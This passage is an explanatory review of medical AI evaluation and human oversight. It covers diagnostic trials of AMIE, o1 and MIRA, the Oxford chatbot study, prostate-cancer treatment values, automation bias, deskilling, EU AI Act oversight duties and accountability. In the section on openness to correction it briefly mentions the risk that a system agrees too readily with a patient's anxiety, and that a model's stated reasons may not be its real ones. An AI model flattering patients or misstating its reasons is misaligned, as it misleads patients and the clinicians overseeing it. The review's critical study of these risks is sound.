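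AMIE presented its diagnoses tentatively, as possibilities to discuss with a doctor. But the researchers found from its working notes that its uncertainty fell by a similar amount over the conversation whether or not its final list of diagnoses was right. A patient therefore couldn't have relied on its growing confidence as a sign that it was correct. A system conveys uncertainty well only if it is less sure in the cases it gets wrong, however carefully it words its answers.

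Two further patients left the trial because their conversations revealed that they wanted to discuss something other than the reason in the clinic's records. One raised a pregnancy-related matter and the other their mental health, both of which the trial excluded. Conversation is often useful because it can bring out such concerns, and a system that handles only the recorded complaint needs to pass the patient to someone who can deal with the real one.

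### Diagnosis from records and from a simulated patient

Two other results from 2026, which attracted attention as victories of AI over doctors, tested less of the conversation. The first, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, appeared in *Science* on 30 April and shares some authors with the Boston trial. It tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons in writing before it answers.

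Part of the study used difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and written case descriptions. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), one of the researchers says that o1 outperformed a very large group of physicians on these. In the other part, the team gave o1 and two doctors the health records of 76 emergency patients at three stages of their care, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers did not tidy up the records first.

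Other physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that at the first stage, when a health worker decides how urgent a case is, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for 67.1% of the 76 patients. The two doctors did so for 50.0% and 55.3%.

This is impressive, because there is little information to go on at that stage. But hospital staff, not o1, had talked to the patients, decided what to ask next, and written down the answers. The study tested how well o1 interprets a history, and its stated conclusions cover only reasoning from text. The doctors also worked from files, without the patient in front of them.

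The second result concerns MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), a system that works in a copy of a hospital's electronic records. It questions a patient, orders tests, interprets the results and proposes treatment. According to Nature Asia's summary of their Nature paper, Jakob Kather and colleagues tested MIRA on more than 500 real emergency cases. On 311 of these, they compared it with doctors working under the same conditions. The Decoder reports that MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, against 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and doctors in training.

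The cardiologist Topol writes in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that accuracy clearly improved, but that four physicians are a very small comparison group and the cases covered only eight conditions. A doctor who knew that every patient had one of eight diseases would find diagnosis much easier than it is in a real emergency department.

Unlike o1, MIRA had to take a history, but its patient was a second AI that answered only from the medical record. A doctor had written that record after questioning the real patient, so it contained mostly what doctors think worth asking about. The simulated patient couldn't, for example, remember halfway through the conversation that her mother had died of the same illness, unless someone had already recorded it. She also had no life that a treatment could disrupt, so neither MIRA nor the doctors had to find out what mattered to her.

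### Good answers that don't reach the user

A correct answer in the lists of diagnoses from AMIE, o1 and MIRA counts as a success even if the patient would not have understood it. A randomised study led by Oxford researchers and published in Nature Medicine in 2026 measured what people concluded after using a chatbot. Andrew Bean and his colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public a description of a medical problem. The participants had to say which conditions might explain it and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever source they would normally use at home.

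The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they were no better than the other group at choosing what to do. The chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but people often left out important symptoms and didn't reliably pick the right suggestion from several. The Boston researchers cite similar evidence that patients can't always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate.

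The study shows that a test of a model alone can greatly overestimate how much the model will help people. It doesn't show that doctors explain things better, because it had no group who talked to a doctor, and patients misunderstand doctors too. The participants also weren't ill, and developers have since replaced all three models. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, the results didn't predict how badly real people would do, which is a reason for caution about MIRA's simulated patient.

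AMIE may have solved half of this problem. It leads the conversation and asks about missing information, while the chatbots in the Oxford study mostly waited for people to describe their symptoms. AMIE's results in Boston suggest that it usually got the facts it needed. But the researchers there measured whether its list included the right diagnosis, not whether patients could say afterwards which diagnosis was likely or when to seek urgent help. Evaluators could ask patients this directly, as some doctors already do by having them explain the plan in their own words.

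### Two men with the same biopsy

Doctors use the term *management reasoning* for choosing a treatment, following it up, and deciding when to change it. Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026) extended AMIE to this task in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. The study compared AMIE with 21 doctors in 100 scenarios that ran over several visits, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). AMIE looked up clinical guidelines to support its plans, which specialists judged at least as good as the doctors'.

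Guidelines settle many such questions, but sometimes, as with early prostate cancer, they allow several treatments and leave the choice to the patient. In the British ProtecT trial, researchers took 1,643 men whose cancer hadn't spread and randomly assigned them to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, which means regular tests, with treatment only if the cancer seems to be progressing.

| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
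|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer within about 15 years | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Used pads for leaking urine, 7 to 12 years later | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |

The differences in deaths are small enough to be due to chance. Compared with monitoring, surgery kept the cancer from spreading in about five more men in every hundred, but about eleven more were using pads years later. It also left more men unable to have sex.

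Suppose two men of 62 have identical biopsy results and are equally healthy. One drives a coach for a living, has an active sex life and doesn't worry much between tests. The other nursed a friend who died of prostate cancer, loses sleep over his own, and would gladly wear incontinence pads to reduce the chance that it spreads. The first man has good reasons to choose monitoring and the second to choose surgery. Software that recommended the same treatment to both because their biopsies match would be wrong about one of them, however accurately it read the biopsies and predicted the outcomes.

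The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this argument in 2019 about Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments. She warned that if developers build fixed and hidden value judgements into such a program, medicine may return to a time when doctors decided what was good for their patients. If a program ranks treatments by how long patients survive, its developers have already decided for the coach driver that survival matters most. McDougall wanted programs that can take each patient's values into account, and thought they could help patients reflect on what they want. She didn't conclude that only people should recommend treatment.

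Software could work from a form on which the two men rate survival, continence and sex from one to ten, but many people don't have such ratings ready. The coach driver may not realise how much leaking would matter until someone asks what he would do on a four-hour drive. A language model can ask that question, and more patiently than a busy surgeon. A surgeon who believes in surgery may also steer men towards it. So the argument from values rules out software that recommends treatment without learning what the patient wants, and counts equally against doctors who do the same.

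The results from AMIE, o1 and MIRA don't establish how well AI finds out what patients want. Evaluators could test this by having two actors play men with the same biopsy result but different priorities, which they reveal only if asked. A good doctor or a good system should make different plans for the two men. If the plans were the same, a high score for following guidelines would not be reassuring.

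### Empathy and openness to correction

The actors in the text study rated AMIE higher than the doctors for involving them in decisions as well as for empathy, which counts in its favour. But actors have no illness and won't have to live with the treatment, so they have little reason to press an objection. The patients in the Boston trial did have a stake, but AMIE wasn't making treatment decisions, and more than a fifth of them said they couldn't rate how well it involved them in those decisions or that the question didn't apply.

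A doctor or an AI can be rated empathetic without being open to correction. Suppose a patient says that a tablet made her ankles swell. One doctor might reply warmly and attentively but leave the prescription the same, while another might answer curtly and change it. The first would probably be rated more empathetic, even though only the second took account of what she said.

Tu, Palepu and colleagues had AMIE practise on simulated conversations, with another copy of the model as critic. The critic's criteria were empathy and professionalism, answers to the patient's latest question, and enough questions to reach at least two likely diagnoses. None of the listed criteria rewards revising a plan after a good objection. AMIE may still do this well, but its empathy ratings are weak evidence of it, because it had practised empathy.

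Changing the plan when a patient objects isn't always right either. Someone with a cold may insist on antibiotics, which won't help, and a good doctor declines and explains why. The physicians who watched AMIE's conversations in Boston mentioned a related risk, that it might agree too readily with a patient's anxiety about her health. A system that gave in to every objection would look flexible, but patients would in effect be choosing their own treatment.

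Openness to correction therefore means changing the plan when there is good reason to and keeping it when there isn't. Evaluators could measure both by having actors raise objections partway through a consultation, some sound, such as an allergy missing from the record, and some mistaken, such as a neighbour's theory about vaccines. They would count how often the system, and doctors in the same scenarios, responded correctly to each kind. Since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, they should also rerun each conversation without the objection to check that the objection caused the change in plan. The nearest existing result is the rating for acknowledging mistakes, on which AMIE had no significant lead.

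### Authority to change the decision

A system that recognises a good objection may still be unable to act on it. Suppose a hospital's software schedules a man for surgery and a chatbot explains the decision to him. He says he would rather have monitoring, and the chatbot replies that this is a reasonable choice for someone in his position. If the chatbot can't cancel the operation or refer the matter to someone who can, this isn't dialogue in the full sense, because he can ask questions, add facts and object, but must go elsewhere to have the decision reconsidered.

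Doctors in the Boston trial compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. Such a student may talk to a patient for an hour and have no power to change her treatment. Patients don't usually regard these conversations as a sham, because the student reports to a doctor who can change the plan. An AI system without authority can take part in real dialogue in the same way, provided that the patient's objection reaches someone with the power and the duty to reconsider.

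The Boston clinic sent the doctors each conversation before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, the doctors said they hadn't had a chance to look at the conversation or its summary. Those patients could repeat themselves when they saw the doctor. If software had made the decision and no appointment followed, an objection in an unread conversation would have had no effect.

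A hospital could instead authorise the software to change the decision itself. According to Fortune, Utah's prescription system works without a physician in the loop, although physicians were to review every order in its first phase. The system's authority is narrow. A patient can get her usual tablets from it, but if she feels dizzy and wants a lower dose, she needs somebody who can prescribe it. In her case, how quickly the chatbot hands her over matters more than how well it converses.

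Giving software more authority would let it act on more of patients' objections, but it would also make mistaken concessions more harmful. If a chatbot that can only talk wrongly agrees that a patient should stop her heart medicine, a pharmacist or doctor may still correct the error. If it can cancel the prescription, it has to be much better at telling good objections from bad ones. A hospital should therefore extend the software's authority only to the kinds of decision where tests with both good and bad objections show that it can distinguish them. For other decisions, the hospital needs a person who can listen to the patient and change the plan.

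## Whether a human overseer can supply what the AI lacks

A hospital could let software make the diagnosis and keep a clinician to explain the result, answer the patient's questions and step in when the software was wrong. If this worked, patients would get both the software's accuracy and a conversation with someone who can change the plan. The software and clinician together might then meet the requirement to match human performance in every respect, even if the software alone didn't.

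This compromise lies between advice and replacement, because an overseer lets the software's decision stand unless she sees a reason to stop it. She can supply what the software lacks only under certain conditions:

- She can tell when the software is wrong.
- She has enough time to look at the case properly.
- She has the authority to change the decision, and using it doesn't put her job at risk.
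- She keeps the skill to judge cases herself, even after years in which software has judged them first.

### How an overseer can make accurate software worse

Suppose software diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and an overseer reviews every case. She corrects 40 of the software's 100 errors but wrongly overrules 60 of its 900 correct diagnoses because they look odd to her. Together they get 880 right, 20 fewer than the software alone.

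An overseer improves accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct diagnoses that she wrongly overrules. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, *c* has to be more than nine times *f*. If it is wrong 2% of the time, *c* has to be more than 49 times *f*. An overseer who improved the first version of a program could therefore make a better version worse, even if she was as careful as before. She might still be worth having if the errors she catches are missed cancers and the ones she adds are needless tests.

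Researchers call it *complementarity* when a person and an algorithm together do better than either would alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give an invented example of a pair that does worse than either would alone. A doctor and an algorithm rate the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 in two equally common kinds of case. The table shows the average error in grades.

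| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of case | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Second kind of case | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The doctor trusts the algorithm in the wrong cases. She gives her own judgement 90% of the weight in the first kind of case, where the algorithm is better, and 10% in the second, where she is better. If she swapped these weights, the average error would fall to about 0.47 and the pair would outperform the algorithm alone.

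In the second kind of case, the pair's error would still be slightly higher than the doctor's alone, at about 0.52 instead of 0.50. Donahue and colleagues show that this problem is general in their model, which assumes that the pair's error in each kind of case lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. The pair can beat the algorithm only if the doctor is better than the algorithm in some kinds of case, and in those her answers get worse unless she ignores the algorithm completely. So if evaluators count each group's accuracy as a dimension, a pair can achieve complementarity and still fail the every-respect rule.

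### How well clinicians do with AI

In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. Gupta's source is probably the meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues that *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes. Liu and colleagues found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

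A seven-point improvement is a good reason for a hospital to give its doctors AI advice. But to find out whether an overseer adds anything, the hospital has to compare doctors using the AI with the AI alone, and the evidence from that comparison is less favourable. The finding about handing cases on is also discouraging, because an overseer usually sees a case after the software has judged it.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which some physicians could use GPT-4 and others had only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of such research, physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access to GPT-4 could have matched that score by adopting its answers, so they must have disregarded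 good advice or failed to ask for it usefully. Developers have since replaced GPT-4, but a more accurate model doesn't by itself make doctors better at using it.

Oversight worked better in a trial of Google's AMIE with general cardiologists. They reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, according to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. Cardiologists who oversaw AMIE usually noticed such statements, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. At least some of the mistakes were easy to check. For example, AMIE mentioned an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report didn't explicitly state. A wrong conclusion that software draws from correctly reported facts is harder to notice.

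The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses. People and AI made different kinds of error, so each could compensate for the other. The researchers used written cases, not real patients. A hospital that assigns one overseer to each program couldn't expect the same benefit, since much of it may come from having several people.

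### The Kenyan trial

Most of this research measures diagnoses, but a 2026 trial in Kenya measured what happened to patients. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, researchers randomly assigned clinicians at 16 primary care clinics to use electronic records with or without AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool read the clinician's notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal, which the clinician was free to ignore. More than 9,600 patients took part.

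A panel of experienced clinicians, who didn't know which notes came from which group, judged the treatment plans to be better with AI. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an article by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that the diagnoses were better too. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. NPR also mentions a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which wasn't statistically significant either. That figure may come from a statistical adjustment, since the raw rates don't show a decrease.

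The trial was too small to show whether patients benefited. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. London's demand for trials that measure patients' outcomes may therefore be impractical for much of primary care.

The trial also reversed the usual roles by having the software check the clinician. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until the tool prompted her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Because the baby was in front of her, she could test the software's warning within moments, which an overseer who sees only a file and a verdict can't do.

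An earlier study of AI Consult shows that careful checking requires coaching, monitoring and extra time. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. At first, though, they ignored over 35% of its critical warnings, and reviewers judged that two patients who died might have lived if clinicians had followed the tool's alerts. Managers had to coach clinicians and track the alerts they ignored. Clinicians also spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each patient with the tool, versus 13.0 without it. A hospital that introduces AI to save staff time may not want to pay for those extra minutes.

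### Automation bias

Overseers can also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and all had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate such output critically. They put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases when the recommendations were unaltered, and in 76.1% when the recommendations for three of the six cases contained planted errors.

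If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group got about 62% of the altered ones right. Physicians often reached the correct diagnosis despite bad advice, but a hospital couldn't rely on them to catch most errors. Because every physician had access to ChatGPT, the trial can't show how they would have done without it.

Experience may protect people from this bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans as normal without AI, but only 23% when AI had falsely marked an aneurysm on them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. With so few readers, the exact percentages mean little, but the result suggests that hospitals should give oversight to senior specialists.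 Their time is also the most expensive, so hospitals have a financial motive to use junior staff.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. Overseers are therefore likely to be least effective where no independent test of the output exists, such as when software predicts which patients will deteriorate overnight.

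Human overseers may also defer to an AI to protect themselves. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker imagines an expert who may decide that agreeing with an AI is less risky than having to defend overruling it after something has gone wrong. An overseer in that position has only formal authority. To give her real authority, a hospital would have to investigate harmful approvals as thoroughly as harmful overrides.

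### Does the overseer keep her skill?

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes how four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, which doctors then used for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

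The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. But the study was observational, and patients in the two periods differed in sex and use of sedation. Adjusting for these differences may not have removed their effect. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the UK's Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might only have changed their habits.

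A Norwegian trial later tested the same question more directly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

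| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients where necessary, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also used different software and counted different growths.

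Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating, and the two results together leave the question open. The Polish and Norwegian doctors in these studies still searched every bowel themselves, whereas an overseer might only approve what software has found. She would get much less practice, so her skill could decline faster than theirs. A new doctor who had only worked as an overseer might never develop that skill.

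Some loss of skill could be acceptable. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise one part of a task less because they are concentrating on another, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong. They recommend regular sessions with the software switched off, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it.

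### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

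Under the Omnibus, these duties apply to listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

The two articles cover authority and training fairly well. But neither sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch or a minimum time for each case, and neither requires anyone to test whether an overseer can still do the job without the software. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still followed some of the planted errors, so making overseers aware of automation bias isn't enough. A hospital could therefore appoint a qualified overseer with the power to reverse any diagnosis who still rarely notices a mistake.

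### Relaying a verdict that nobody can explain

Suppose opaque software recommends a biopsy and the overseer has to tell the patient why. She can do this in at least three ways.

A doctor reviewing the software's recommendation might see on the scans that a lump has grown, and give that as a justification that another doctor can check. If she sees nothing unusual, she could say so and tell the patient that the software is usually right about people like them, but that nobody knows what it responded to this time. That is honest and gives the patient a reason to trust the recommendation, but it doesn't explain why the software singled them out.

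Third, she might see nothing clear but tell the patient that a shadow "looks suspicious" because the software has flagged something. She would then be inventing an explanation, perhaps without knowing it. In Johansson and colleagues' experiment with photographs, people sincerely explained choices they had never made. An overseer given a verdict may be just as ready to find reasons for it, and the patient couldn't tell her account from a genuine one.

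Hospitals could test for this by giving overseers simulated cases in which some of the software's verdicts had been reversed, and asking them to explain each verdict to an actor. If the overseers explained the false verdicts as fluently as the true ones, their explanations would not be evidence that a diagnosis was sound.

An overseer can still help a patient without explaining the software. Chris Baber, a computer scientist writing for CREST, a British centre for security research, argues that an explanation should be a conversation about how different answers reflect different preferences and outcomes. A doctor can discuss with a patient what a biopsy involves, what might happen if she waits, and which risk worries her more, without knowing how the software reached its recommendation. This would satisfy many patients who have a choice of treatment, but it does little for a patient whom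 software has ranked low for a transplant unless the overseer can also find out which facts lowered her rank.

### Who answers for the error?

When a doctor misses a tumour, the patient knows whom to complain about. With AI, Sánchez writes, accountability is spread across the developers, the organisations that introduce a system and the people who use it. Naming a human overseer seems to make one person responsible again, but whether it is fair to blame her depends on what she could have done to prevent the error.

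The clinicians in Kenya kept responsibility for every diagnosis and prescription, which was reasonable because they examined the patients and made the decisions. It would be unreasonable to hold an overseer responsible in the same way if she had 30 seconds for each scan and the software had missed a tumour too faint for most radiologists to see. The hospital decided how many scans she had to review, and the developer knew, or should have known, which tumours the software tends to miss.

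A hospital overseer should answer for errors that a competent colleague with the same time and information would have caught. The hospital and the software's developer should answer for the rest. Otherwise the hospital could use the overseer mainly to take the blame, and would have less reason to improve the software or hire more staff. Whoever was at fault, the patient also needs the error corrected and compensation for it, without having to work out which of the three to pursue.

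Little is known about how well human overseers make up in practice for what an AI lacks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely test them.

### Does oversight satisfy the every-respect rule?

The rule applies to the whole process, so an overseer's contribution counts. She can match the old process on dialogue if she meets patients and can change their treatment, and on accountability if the hospital divides responsibility fairly. She and the software together must be as accurate as the doctors who did the work before, and they can pass this test even if the software would be more accurate without her. The 52 studies suggest that many such pairs could pass on average, but Donahue and colleagues' result is a reason to check each group of patients separately.

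Explanation is the hardest part of human performance for an AI and its overseer to match. Patients may lose nothing if the overseer can find her own reasons in the scan or the test results. But if she can't, and the software is opaque, she can't supply the missing explanation, and the process fails the rule wherever doctors used to give patients real reasons.

A process that passes may also stop passing. Suppose doctors used to diagnose 920 of 1,000 patients correctly. The software gets 900 right, and the overseer corrects 40 of its errors but overrules 10 correct diagnoses, so together they get 930 right and pass. Five years later she corrects only 20 errors and still overrules 10 correct diagnoses. The pair now gets 910 right and fails, although the software hasn't changed. The hospital may also be unable to go back to the old process, because its doctors can no longer get 920 right by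 themselves.

Nobody knows whether this would happen, or how quickly, so a hospital can't approve the pair once and assume that it will keep passing. It has to repeat the test on cases with known answers and compare the results with the doctors' results from before the software arrived. A comparison with its current doctors could mislead, since they may have lost skill too. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such a loss of skill has already made AI look better than it is in some colonoscopy trials. Sessions without the software would give overseers practice, and so would the random set of cases that Engstrom and Ho wanted agencies to reserve for people.

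If a hospital can't keep its overseers in practice, it should assess the software as if it would run unsupervised. Developers have done this for narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and no specialist reviewed the images at the clinic. The software identified 87.2% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.
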